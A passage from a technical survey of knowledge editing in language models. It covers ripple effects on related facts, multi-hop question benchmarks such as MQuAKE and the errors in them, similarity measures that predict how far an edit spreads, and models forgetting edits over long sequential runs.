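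Relation specificity shows how much a single edit can damage other knowledge about its subject. The test uses only questions the model could answer before the edit, so MEMIT's 24.3 on popular facts means that the model lost about three quarters of the tested facts. The same problem appeared on FINE-KED, where ROME and MEMIT preserved facts about other subjects better than facts about the edited one.

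Logical generalization is much harder for edits to popular subjects. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8 for random facts and 5.5 for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the reason is severity, since Wikidata holds almost nine times as many facts about the popular subjects. The filter may add to the difference. On GPT-J it kept 34% of the questions about random facts and 76% of those about popular facts, so the two scores come from differently selected questions.

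Larger models did better. When the group ran ROME on six models with 345 million to 20 billion parameters, the average score rose with size. Which criterion is hardest depends on the editor. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) describes the compositionality questions as the ones on which models do worst, whereas *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the most challenging category. On GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three subsets, both descriptions have some support:

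| Editor | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 |

### The wrong answers

A model that fails to apply a ripple effect might be expected to give its old answer. It would put the tower in Rome but still in France, as if the edit had changed one entry in a list and nothing else. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each combination of model and editor and found that this was the exception:

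| Model and editor | Old answer | No answer, such as "unknown" | Wrong object or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2 XL, in-context editing | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX, in-context editing | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA, in-context editing | 11% | 71% | 18% |

At least 68% of the failures in every row were new errors. An edit therefore often changes the model's answers about related facts without correcting them. This is worse than leaving those answers unchanged, because the model loses an answer that used to be consistent with the rest of its knowledge.

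Counting "unknown" as an erroneous change makes the two editors look more alike than they are. With in-context editing on LLaMA, most failures were refusals to answer, and only 18% were wrong objects or unrelated text. With ROME, the share of wrong objects or unrelated text was almost twice as high. A user would usually prefer "unknown" to a false answer about the tower's country.

### In-context editing on implied facts

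The in-context editor in these tests only adds one sentence before the question, such as "Imagine that Rome would have been the city of the Eiffel Tower". The sentence starts with "Imagine that" because the new fact may contradict what the model has learned. Unlike IKE, this editor uses no worked examples.

This beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA, averaged over the subsets. Some of the LLaMA scores were:

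| Criterion and subset | ROME | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization, random | 54.3 | 71.1 |
| Logical generalization, popular | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Relation specificity, random | 38.9 | 69.6 |
| Relation specificity, popular | 20.6 | 78.0 |

In-context editing leads partly because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. They still encode the tower's height, which helps on any question where the old answer remains right. But in-context editing also leads on logical generalization, where the answer has to change. With the new fact in the prompt, the model can combine it with information about Rome already in its weights while answering. The ROME method instead stores the fact in a value vector optimized to make one answer likely.

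In-context editing still left many implied facts unchanged. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 86.1 on compositionality I for popular facts but only 31.0 on logical generalization, where the much smaller LLaMA scored well above it. Cohen and colleagues read 100 of each model's answers on logical generalization and found that GPT-3 had declined to answer in 49% of cases and LLaMA in 28%. GPT-3's low score may therefore be due as much to declined answers as to faulty reasoning. The questions are probably also harder because they reverse the edited fact. For example, if an edit makes Carminowe Prince's sibling, the model should also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling. In the BAKE tests, IKE failed on about half of such reversed questions.

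*RIPPLECOT* builds on this approach by adding chain-of-thought reasoning to the prompt, in which the model writes out the intermediate steps before it answers.

### Why the filter makes editors hard to compare

The filter keeps only successful edits, and different editors succeed on different ones. Suppose a test has 20 easy edits and 40 hard ones. Editor A succeeds only on the easy edits, and the model then answers half of the questions about implied facts correctly. Editor B succeeds on all 60, and the model answers half of the questions correctly after easy edits and a tenth after hard ones.

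Score of A = 50%
Score of B = (20 × 50% + 40 × 10%) / 60 ≈ 23%

B matches A on the easy edits and also makes 40 edits that A can't, yet its score is less than half as high.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found what looks like a real case of this. They adapted MEMIT to LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion models, which start from masked positions and fill them in over several steps. The adapted editor worked for one-token answers but often failed for longer ones, so they added a correction. They then tried 100 popular edits from RippleEdits, with these results:

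| Model and editor | Edits that passed the filter | Logical generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 44% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5, MEMIT | 99% | 6 |
| LLaDA, adapted MEMIT | 18% | 33 |
| LLaDA, with the correction | 58% | 14 |
| Dream, adapted MEMIT | 20% | 50 |
| Dream, with the correction | 70% | 22 |

With the correction, logical generalization scores are less than half as high on both diffusion models, but they don't change on the edits that succeeded both with and without it. On those edits, the score is 33 for LLaDA and 50 for Dream in either condition. Only nine of them for LLaDA and eight for Dream had suitable questions, far too few to show that the correction is harmless, but the comparison does show that the overall drop may not be a real effect. Across the table, conditions with fewer successful edits also tend to have higher scores, as one would expect if those edits were the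 easier ones.

The same doubt applies to the original results, because Cohen and colleagues filtered the test set separately for each pair of model and editor. In-context editing's 29-point lead on LLaMA is probably too large to come from selection alone, but a gap of a few points between ROME and MEMIT may not reflect a real difference. Scoring editors only on the edits that all of them made successfully would remove the problem but leave a smaller test. Scoring every requested edit would also put all editors on the same set, but the scores would mix efficacy with ripple effects.

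### Similar gradients as an explanation

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose that an edit reaches a related fact if the model stores the two facts in similar weights. To estimate this, they compare gradients, which indicate how each weight affects the probability of an answer. For an edited fact x and a related fact y, with questions q and answers a, their measure is the cosine similarity

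GradSim(x, y) = cos( ∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y) )

A simple calculation shows why this might work. If an editor moved the weights a small step η along the gradient for x, the probability of the answer to y would change by about

ΔP(a_y) ≈ η · ‖∇P(aₓ)‖ · ‖∇P(a_y)‖ · GradSim(x, y)

The two answers become more or less likely together when GradSim is near 1, while changing one barely affects the other when it is near 0. ROME and MEMIT use a formula to change selected layers instead of taking a gradient step, so the measure needs checking against real edits.

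Qin and colleagues checked it on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B, using both editors and mainly the popular subset of RippleEdits. They sampled 50 answers to each question and recorded how often the right one appeared. They also measured how much the edit increased the right answer's log-probability, both on its own and relative to the increase for the edited fact. GradSim correlated positively with these measures (Pearson coefficient up to 0.85). It did not correlate significantly with the likelihood change on the preservation and relation specificity tests, where answers should stay the same.

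The highest coefficient, 0.85, would mean that GradSim accounts for about 72% of the variation (0.85² ≈ 0.72), but typical values are lower. The data points also form two clusters, which the group attributes to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two well-separated clusters can produce a high coefficient even if GradSim predicts little within either. The group notes that the evidence is correlational.

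Three kinds of failure make the explanation more concrete. They all start from an edit that makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- In an over-ripple error, the model gives "Syria" even when asked which language he speaks. GradSim was much higher for "Syria" as the answer than for "Arabic", the correct one.
- With negation, the model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients.
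- When the question was in a different language from the edit, the new answer rarely appeared. On Baichuan, a Chinese-English model, most GradSim values were close to zero.

The abstract links all three to very low GradSim. That fits the questions in another language, but the negation failures had high values. High similarity therefore suggests that an edit will affect the other statement, even one whose meaning requires the opposite change, but not that the edit will spread correctly. The gradients for the tower's height and its country could be equally similar to the edited fact's gradient, although only the country should change.

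### Predicting how far an edit reaches

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a cheaper measure called CLaRE. It needs no gradients. For each fact, the model processes the prompt up to one middle layer, and CLaRE takes the internal state h at the last token of the subject. The score for two facts is the cosine similarity of their states:

CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

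For each of three models, the group took 1,000 pairs of facts and edited one fact in each pair, using five editing methods. They measured how far the edit shifted the model's output for the other fact, either over the whole vocabulary or for the original answer alone. CLaRE's scores correlated with these shifts at 0.70 to 0.92, and GradSim's at 0.31 to 0.69, using Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. CLaRE was 2.7 times as fast as GradSim.

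The outcome in these results is the size of a change, whether it is right or wrong, so they don't show that CLaRE predicts correct ripple effects. Baser and colleagues use "ripple effect" for unintended changes, which would mostly count as damage in the RippleEdits tests. GradSim was designed to predict gains for the right new answer, so the comparison also tests it on a task it wasn't made for.

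CLaRE can't always distinguish the two kinds of change, even in principle. In a decoder-only model, "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower has a height of" produce the same state at "Tower", so their CLaRE score is 1. The prompts in this study usually put the relation first, as in "The place of birth of Audrey Hepburn is", so the state can reflect the relation.

The correlations may also be higher than they would be for randomly chosen pairs. The group selected pairs with a wide range of output changes after a trial edit with AlphaEdit, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation. A separate layer-by-layer analysis, which the paper describes as using the same models, editors and pairs, gives lower correlations for Llama 3. For changes over the whole vocabulary, they are between 0.62 and 0.71, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

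CLaRE is more convincing as a way to choose what to check after an edit. In a collection of 11,427 facts, Kate Winslet's British citizenship scored above 0.7 with 1,257 others in GPT-J. One cluster of closely linked facts covered 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects. Tests like RippleEdits, which stay near the edited subject in a knowledge graph, would miss most of these links.

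### Editing the related facts together

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures both wanted and unwanted changes. The positive ripple rate is the share of facts needing to change that changed correctly. The negative ripple rate is the share of facts that should have stayed the same but went from right to wrong. On GPT-J, five editors averaged a positive rate of 62.5% and a negative rate of 64.7%. AlphaEdit had the second-highest positive rate (66.8%) but also the highest negative rate (71.2%), so a score for implied facts alone would make it look better than it is. GLAME, an editor that uses a knowledge graph, did best on both measures (68.2% and 54.5%).

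Their own editor, joint neighbourhood optimization (JNO), works out the edit and its consequences together. It assembles a list of facts that should change and a list of facts that should stay. For each fact i that should change, it then searches for a value vector vᵢ by minimizing

L = Σ −log P(oᵢ\* | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The term with P makes the model give the new answers. The term with α limits how far each value moves from the current one, more strictly if the fact's key resembles the key of a fact that should stay unchanged (dᵢ is the highest such similarity). The term with β keeps two values close if their keys are close, because a single weight matrix can't easily map similar keys to very different values. JNO rejects the whole edit if the planned vectors don't make the new answers likely enough. Otherwise, it changes the weights with AlphaEdit's method.

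The group made 839 popular edits in sequence, in batches of ten, and scored all of them, including the rejected ones. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Editor | Efficacy | Logical generalization | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
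| JNO, no rejections | 98.9 | 66.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

The improvement of "at least 7.0%" that Huang and colleagues report is relative, and for subject aliasing on Llama 3 it amounts to 4.8 points over the best competing method. Removing the term with α lowered relation specificity from 72.4 to 56.1, and removing the term with β lowered logical generalization from 72.1 to 61.2, so each term roughly has its intended effect.

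JNO rejected only 3.7% of the edits, yet logical generalization was 5.7 points higher than without rejection. The rejected edits are too few to account directly for that gain, so carrying them out probably damaged answers about other edits in the sequence. This interference may also help explain why subject aliasing is so much lower here than the 86.8 or more in the original tests, where each edit was made separately and failed edits didn't count.

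These scores measure something different from the original benchmark, because all the editors in the comparison, not only JNO, received generated facts about what else should change. For example, an editor might get "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" as well as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The model could then name the right country because of the extra edit, without inferring it from the change of city. The method also requires a person or another model to work out the consequences in advance. In a manual check of the facts generated for 200 RippleEdits edits, 95.1% of those that were supposed to change were valid.

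## Questions that need several facts in a row

Answering a multi-hop question takes a chain of facts, and an edit to one of them can change the answer. For example, someone might ask which language people speak in the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, without mentioning a city. RippleEdits includes chains of two facts. *MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark with chains of up to four, and most later work on multi-hop editing uses it.

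### How MQuAKE builds and scores a chain

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark and audit its errors in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*. Its facts come from Wikidata, but only from 37 hand-picked relations and the most common 20% of entities. Each chain links two to four facts, and the object of each fact is the subject of the next. GPT-3.5 then wrote three versions of the question for each chain.

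The counterfactual part, MQuAKE-CF, has 9,218 cases, each with false edits to one to four facts in the chain. Most studies use a subset of 3,000 cases called CF-3K, with 1,000 chains of each length. The other part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases based on real changes, with one edit each. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?"

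A chain of four facts involving the tower could start from its restaurant, Le Jules Verne, with the question "What is the official language of the country where Le Jules Verne is?"

| Step | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Le Jules Verne is inside | the Eiffel Tower | the Eiffel Tower |
| **The Eiffel Tower is in (edited)** | **Paris** | **Rome** |
| That city is in | France | Italy |
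| That country's official language is | French | Italian (new final answer) |

The edit changes only the second fact. The facts that Rome is in Italy and that Italians speak Italian were already stored in the model, so it only has to combine them with the edited fact. The question mentions neither the tower nor Rome.

MQuAKE has three measures. The first, edit success, is the same as efficacy. The second checks whether the model recalls every fact in the new chain when asked about each one separately. The third, multi-hop accuracy, checks the final answer, and a case passes if the model answers any one of the three versions of the question correctly. This is generous, because a model with an independent 20% chance on each version would pass 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the cases. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) therefore also scores the questions individually.

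### From single facts to chains

GPT-J answered 43.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly before any edit, according to *MQuAKE*, and only 7.6% after edits with ROME. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, found similar drops on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. LoRA in the table is fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. The scores are percentages on MQuAKE-CF:

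| Editor | Facts asked separately | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 79.0 | 27.0 |
| LoRA | 66.0 | 27.6 |
| WISE | 38.2 | 24.0 |
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 |

The first row presumably uses the original answers, since an unedited model could hardly get 79% on chains that contain false facts.

Failing to recall single facts can't alone explain ROME's low score on chains. If the model combined facts perfectly and its errors on single facts were independent, it would still answer about 57% of the four-fact questions correctly (0.868⁴ ≈ 0.57). The unedited model also does much worse on chains than on single facts, so much of the gap comes from a general weakness at combining facts without writing down the intermediate steps. The drop from the unedited model's 27.0 to 17.6 for ROME, or to 10.1 for AlphaEdit, is a fairer measure of the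 harm from editing.

Writing the steps down helps somewhat. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, report these scores for GPT-J on the 3,000-case subset with chain-of-thought prompting:

| Editor | All chains | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original answers | 42.8 | 48.9 | 30.7 | 48.9 |
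| Fine-tuning | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| MEND | 11.5 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| ROME | 18.1 | 33.8 | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| MEMIT | 12.3 | 22.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| PMET | 17.0 | 26.7 | 12.8 | 11.7 |

ROME's score of 18.1 is more than twice the 7.6 from the original MQuAKE study, but less than half of what the unedited model scores with its own facts. ROME also did worse when more facts in a chain were edited, scoring 23.8 with one edited fact and 2.6 with four.

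PMET, a close relative of MEMIT, scored 17.0 with written steps and 11.2 without them. Even the lower score overstates the effect of the edits, because the unedited GPT-J already gave the "new" answer 7.7% of the time. Without written steps, the PMET-edited model still gave the old answer to 30% of the questions.

### Looking up a fact midway

Zhang and colleagues describe an edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain. The edited model outputs "Hartford" when asked for Spain's capital, but still outputs "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship. They suspected that the model looks up the same fact in different places depending on whether the question names Spain.

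To check this, they applied the logit lens to the last token of two-hop questions in GPT-J. The logit lens passes an internal state straight to the output layer to show which words it makes most likely. Signs of the unnamed middle entity (here, Spain) peaked in layers 15 to 17, and signs of the answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. Weakening the middle entity's signal in layers 17 to 19 made the right answer less likely, while weakening an unrelated word's signal had no clear effect. A similar test on the MLP layers pointed to layers 17 to 21. In questions that named the subject, the answer didn't depend on such a signal at the last token.

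When a question mentions the Eiffel Tower by name, the early layers that MEMIT edits (3 to 8 in GPT-J) process the name and supply "Rome". If the question mentions only the tower's restaurant, Le Jules Verne, the model may not identify the tower until around layer 16, at the last token. The edited layers have already run by then, and the later layers still supply "Paris".

If this is right, an edit should work when the edited fact comes first in a chain and fail when it comes second. With PMET, it did:

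| Two-hop questions | Edited fact first | Edited fact second |
|---|---|---|
| No edit, as questions | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| PMET, as questions | 64.3 | 2.9 |
| No edit, as unfinished sentences | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| PMET, as unfinished sentences | 43.4 | 4.6 |

Results from Zhong and colleagues, who ran ROME on RippleEdits with the chat version of Llama 2, fit this explanation less well. On popular facts, ROME scored 37.4 when the edited fact came first and 16.2 when it came second, as the explanation predicts. But on random facts, it scored 35.5 when the edited fact came first and 49.5 when it came second. The layer where a model looks up a fact therefore can't be the only influence on these scores.

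### Editors that reach the later layers

IFMET, the editor that Zhang and colleagues built on their explanation, makes each edit twice. It first uses PMET in the early layers with an ordinary prompt. It then edits deeper layers with a two-hop prompt that ends in the edited fact, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is".

When the model answered without writing out its steps, the score on chains where the edited fact comes late rose from 6.5 with PMET to 33.4, and the score across all chains rose from 11.2 to 23.0. The model still gave the old answer about as often as the new one (23.1% against 23.0%). When it wrote out its steps, the average score reached 31.0.

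Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that both the prompt and the depth matter. On a smaller set, the full method scored 28.4. Using the two-hop prompt in the early layers gave 15.1, and using the ordinary prompt in the deep layers gave 17.7, both close to PMET's 15.9. However, the group built the two-hop prompts from MQuAKE's own facts, so some prompts may resemble the test questions.

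Yao and colleagues traced the middle entity through the model. For example, they took the prompt "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is" and replaced the internal representation of France at the last token with that of China, which should change the answer to the renminbi. Such replacements changed the answer as expected in 85% of cases on Llama 3 and 97% on Qwen2.5. On questions that Llama 3 consistently failed, the middle entity was detectable at the last token in only 18% of cases, compared with 68% for questions it got right. When it did appear, it was usually late, at around layer 21 of 32.

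The editor CaKE fine-tunes the model on short exercises that require it to use the new fact. The exercises give things temporary properties to avoid revealing test answers, as in "Japan is colored green. The capital city of the country colored in green is". On MQuAKE-CF, CaKE scored 57.3 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, more than three times ROME's score. IFMET scored 23.2 in the CaKE paper's reimplementation. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, CaKE scored 65.4 and LoRA 53.2, so the exercises added less on the larger model.

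### Able to say it but not to use it

Shi (2026) argues in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that averages like these hide a failure, because they mix two kinds of question that RippleEdits scores separately. If the edited fact comes last in the chain, as in "In which city is Le Jules Verne?", the answer is Rome, the word the editor trained the model to say. If another fact follows, the model has to use Rome to reach a further answer, such as the Tiber.

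Fine-tuning scored between 81% and 89% on questions of the first kind but only 30% on the second, where another fact follows the edited one. The first kind made up 241 of the 300 test cases for Qwen2.5, so it largely determined the average. On that model, CaKE scored 75% overall but 27% on the second kind, slightly below fine-tuning. The unedited model answered 54% of the second kind correctly with its original facts.

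PMET showed the opposite pattern, doing well when the edited fact came first and badly when it came second. Multi-hop editing therefore seems to fail in at least two ways. An editor that works in the early layers changes what the model retrieves when a question names the tower, and later steps can use the result, but the model misses the edit if it reaches the tower late. Fine-tuning makes the model likely to say "Rome" but may not give the next step a representation of Rome it can use.

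Shi tested the second part directly. After fine-tuning, the internal state for the edited phrase at layer 24 of Qwen2.5's 28 layers was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23%. Replacing that state with the unedited model's state for the new entity raised the score on unfinished sentences from 21–28% to about 54%, so the model could take the next step if given the right starting state.

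LEGIBLE, Shi's editor, adds this goal to fine-tuning:

L_read = ‖h(description) − e(new object)‖² / ‖e(new object)‖²

For the tower, h is the edited model's state at the end of "the city of the Eiffel Tower", and e is the original model's state when it reads "Rome" in "This is about Rome". A further term holds the corresponding states for other subjects in place. The scores on questions where another fact follows the edited one were:

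| Model | No edit, original facts | Fine-tuning | CaKE | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 30 | 27 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 30 | 34 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 30 | 31 | 63 |

LEGIBLE's lead over the unedited model may come partly from easier questions, since the new objects are apparently easier to reason about than the old ones. When Shi put the new entity's state into an *unedited* Qwen2.5, the model completed 68% of the unfinished sentences correctly, compared with 51% when it used its own facts. Each case had its own set of added weights, so the results don't show whether one model could hold many such edits.

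### Keeping the edits outside the model

MeLLo, the method proposed in *MQuAKE*, avoids the problem because the model doesn't have to combine facts internally. It stores every edit as a sentence in an external memory. The model splits the question into steps and proposes an answer to the first. A search program then fetches the stored sentence closest in meaning, and if that sentence contradicts the proposed answer, the model changes its answer to match. That answer becomes the subject of the next step. For the tower, the second step would be "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?" Because this question names the subject of the edit, the search can find the edit directly.

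MeLLo's score depends on the search and on how well the model follows the format. Zhong and colleagues report that with Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama, it scored 20.3 with one edited case in memory and 10.2 with all 3,000. On the real changes in MQuAKE-T, the score fell from 84.4 to 51.3. A stronger model doesn't guarantee a better score, since in tests by Yao and colleagues MeLLo scored 16.1 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 6.4 with the 70-billion-parameter version.

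MeLLo's search sometimes retrieves the wrong edit. When a question asked for the capital of the country where the film *Premam* originated, the model correctly named India, but MeLLo fetched an edit about Carnatic music coming from Poland, so the next step asked for Poland's capital. Li, Tian and colleagues, in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, call fixed step-by-step pipelines brittle for this reason. GWalk, by Zhong and colleagues, avoids many such mistakes by storing edits as triples and looking up the subject and relation separately. On their corrected version of the 3,000 cases, it scored 66.3 with Vicuna and 71.5 with Llama 3.1.

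A high score here shows that a model can split up a question, read an edit and recall the unedited facts one at a time. The model's weights don't change, so the score doesn't measure the effect of editing them.

A correct final answer doesn't show that the model followed the right steps. A model asked for the capital of the country where the tower stands could answer "Rome" just by repeating the edit. *PokeMQA* (2023), which builds on MeLLo's approach, therefore adds hop-wise accuracy, which requires every intermediate answer to match the correct chain. This measure works only for methods that write out their steps.

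PokeMQA also trains some of its components on other MQuAKE cases. Zhong and colleagues worried that this could favour PokeMQA, since the whole benchmark uses the same 37 relations. In their test with Vicuna, PokeMQA scored 30.8 on edited cases from the training portion and 3.3 on those held out. GWalk's score also fell on the held-out cases, but only from 62.1 to 44.6.

### Errors in the benchmark

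Many of MQuAKE's labels become wrong when a model receives the edits from more than one case. One case changes Helsinki's official language from Finnish to Black Speech, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien. Another changes the creator of Finnish to William Shakespeare, and its question is who created the official language of the city where the game company Housemarque has its headquarters. Housemarque is in Helsinki, so a model that applied both edits would answer "Tolkien", but the label is "Shakespeare".

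Zhong and colleagues found these errors in the 3,000-case subset:

| Error | Cases affected |
|---|---|
| Another case's edit changes a fact that should stay the same | 998, with all cases edited |
| All three versions of the question leave out part of the chain | 672 |
| Exact duplicate | 4 |
| Two edits give the same fact different new answers | 3 |

The omissions can make a case impossible to solve. One chain goes from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but all three questions are only about Mohler's religion.

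The audit's headline figure, that errors affect up to 76% of cases, is for MQuAKE-T with 100 edited cases and counts *unedited* cases whose labels those edits make wrong. This problem didn't affect the original tests, which scored only edited cases, but it matters for anyone who also wants to check locality.

The group's software corrects the conflicts by hiding any edit that belongs to another case and would break the chain under test. With all 3,000 cases edited, this correction alone raised GWalk's score on Llama 3.1 from 39.6 to 71.4. Rewriting the incomplete questions alone raised it to 45.1, and all corrections together raised it to 71.5. The gain from hiding edits is surprisingly large. If the results on the other 2,002 cases stayed the same, GWalk must have correctly answered about 96% of the 998 corrected cases, compared with at most 59% of the others. Hiding edits may therefore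 have made the test easier as well as more accurate.

The corrections changed the scores of weaker methods less. On Vicuna with 1,000 edited cases, MeLLo scored 14.4 before the corrections and 14.6 after, while GWalk's score rose from 36.1 to 57.4. The errors had hidden much of the difference between the two methods. The MQuAKE team has since released a corrected subset that removes the conflicts between edited cases, but 633 of its cases still have incomplete questions.

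Edits in a model's weights can't be hidden case by case, so Zhong and colleagues also selected 6,334 cases that don't conflict. On these, with Llama 3 and 100 edited cases, GWalk scored 67.0, MEND 13.0 and ROME below 1. These scores include questions that no edit affects, so ROME's result probably reflects general damage to the model more than trouble combining several facts.

### Models that write out their reasoning

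Models trained to reason at length before answering should in principle do better on these questions. If a model writes "Le Jules Verne is in the Eiffel Tower", the next step starts from text that names the tower, and an edit in the early layers can take effect. Results on GPT-J offer limited support for this. On chains where the edited fact comes late, writing out the steps raised PMET's score from 6.5 to 11.9, but GPT-J dates from 2021 and was not trained to reason this way.

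Recent work mostly teaches models to reason about edits given as text. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) has a language model produce worked examples that pick out the relevant edit, reason from it and then answer. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) makes the task harder by including as many as two irrelevant facts for each fact the question needs. *Reason-KE++* (2025) warns that a model can still take shortcuts if nothing checks its intermediate steps.

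Like MeLLo, these methods test how well a model uses an edit it can read. Shi tested weight edits to Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, although the model can reason at length. Its score of 30% after fine-tuning therefore shows how poorly it combines an edited fact with others internally. The score could be quite different if the model first wrote out each step.

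## What happens to a model after hundreds or thousands of edits

Many of the scores so far come from models that had received a single edit. Keeping a model up to date would take thousands of edits to the same model. An edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would have to keep working after all the later ones.

### Four ways to make 1,000 edits

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, sort editing protocols by two choices: whether the model keeps its earlier edits, and whether each update contains one fact or several. For 1,000 edits, the usual protocols are:

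| Protocol | Updates to the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single edits with a reset | One per model | 1,000 models with one edit each |
| One large batch | 1 | One model with 1,000 edits |
| One edit at a time | 1,000 in a row | One model with 1,000 edits |
| Batches of 100 in sequence | 10 in a row | One model with 1,000 edits |

An editor like MEMIT can fit all the new facts together in a single batch. Sequential editing applies updates one after another, so each update starts from weights that earlier ones have changed and may undo some of those earlier edits. Tests that reset the model after each edit can't detect this interference.

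### Testing at once or after the last edit

Let f_t be the model after t edits, and let x_t and y_t be the question and new answer of edit number t. Over T edits, there are two ways to score the same questions:

immediate success = (1/T) Σ 1[ f_t(x_t) = y_t ]
retention = (1/T) Σ 1[ f_T(x_t) = y_t ]

Testers measure immediate success by asking the model where the tower is right after the tower edit, and retention by asking after the last edit of the run. If every edit worked but erased the one before it, immediate success would be 100%, but retention after 1,000 edits would be 0.1%, because only the last edit would remain.

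*Beyond Endpoint Scores* (Choi, 2026) reports a large gap of this kind with WISE. In a run of 200 edits, every edit succeeded when tested immediately, but the model scored only 39% on a multiple-choice test of the accumulated edits. The unedited model scored about 40%, which is the fairer comparison because the immediate test has a different format. In a second run, where every edit concerned the same relation (which sports team a person belongs to), the model scored 33%, and a single answer made up 80% of its output. Choi limits the finding to one software setup of WISE.

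Studies of long runs also track locality and three measures of the model as a whole:

- **Downstream tasks** are ordinary tasks unrelated to the edits, such as summarizing a text or judging whether a review is positive.
- **Perplexity** has the same formula as in the locality tests, but the text is ordinary prose instead of single facts. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50, and lower is better.
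- **Weight change** is the distance between the edited layer and its original version.

### Early long runs on T5

Some of the first long runs used an encoder-decoder model. Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 sequential zsRE edits to a T5 model with 60 million parameters. They then tested it on the edits and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that T5 could answer fairly well beforehand. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

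| Editor | Natural Questions | Edited questions |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 72 | 31 |
| Fine-tuning | 56 | 82 |
| Fine-tuning, with retraining on all past edits | 27 | 99 |
| MEND | 25 | 27 |
| Defer | 72 | 31 |
| GRACE | 69 | 96 |

Periodically retraining the model on past edits preserved nearly all of them, but the model lost most of its original ability. Defer, a variant of an earlier memory-based editor, scored the same as the unedited model on both measures, so its edits apparently had no lasting effect. GRACE did well on both, but the test was easier than one with 1,000 unrelated facts would be. GRACE needed only 137 codebook entries, and each entry holds one answer, so the edits had at most 137 different answers.

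Hartvigsen and colleagues also made 3,000 edits with GRACE and measured its retention after each one. They considered this sequence extremely long because Hase and colleagues had found that editing performance dropped sharply after only ten edits.

### A slow decline, then a sudden one

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli tracked how models decline as edits accumulate. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, using four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact records. No subject appeared twice in a sample, so the edits never contradicted each other. They used longer sequences for MEMIT. About every ten edits, they checked how many earlier edits the model had forgotten and tested it on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tests.

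With ROME, a model degrades gradually at first and then suddenly. For the first few hundred edits, nearly every new edit succeeds, so efficacy looks perfect. Meanwhile, the neighbourhood score falls steadily, the model forgets a slowly growing share of earlier edits, and its GLUE scores often decline. Then all the measures change abruptly at about the same edit. The model forgets almost all the earlier edits, its GLUE scores drop to zero, and new edits start to fail. The edited layer's distance from its original weights, which had been rising slowly, jumps at the same point.

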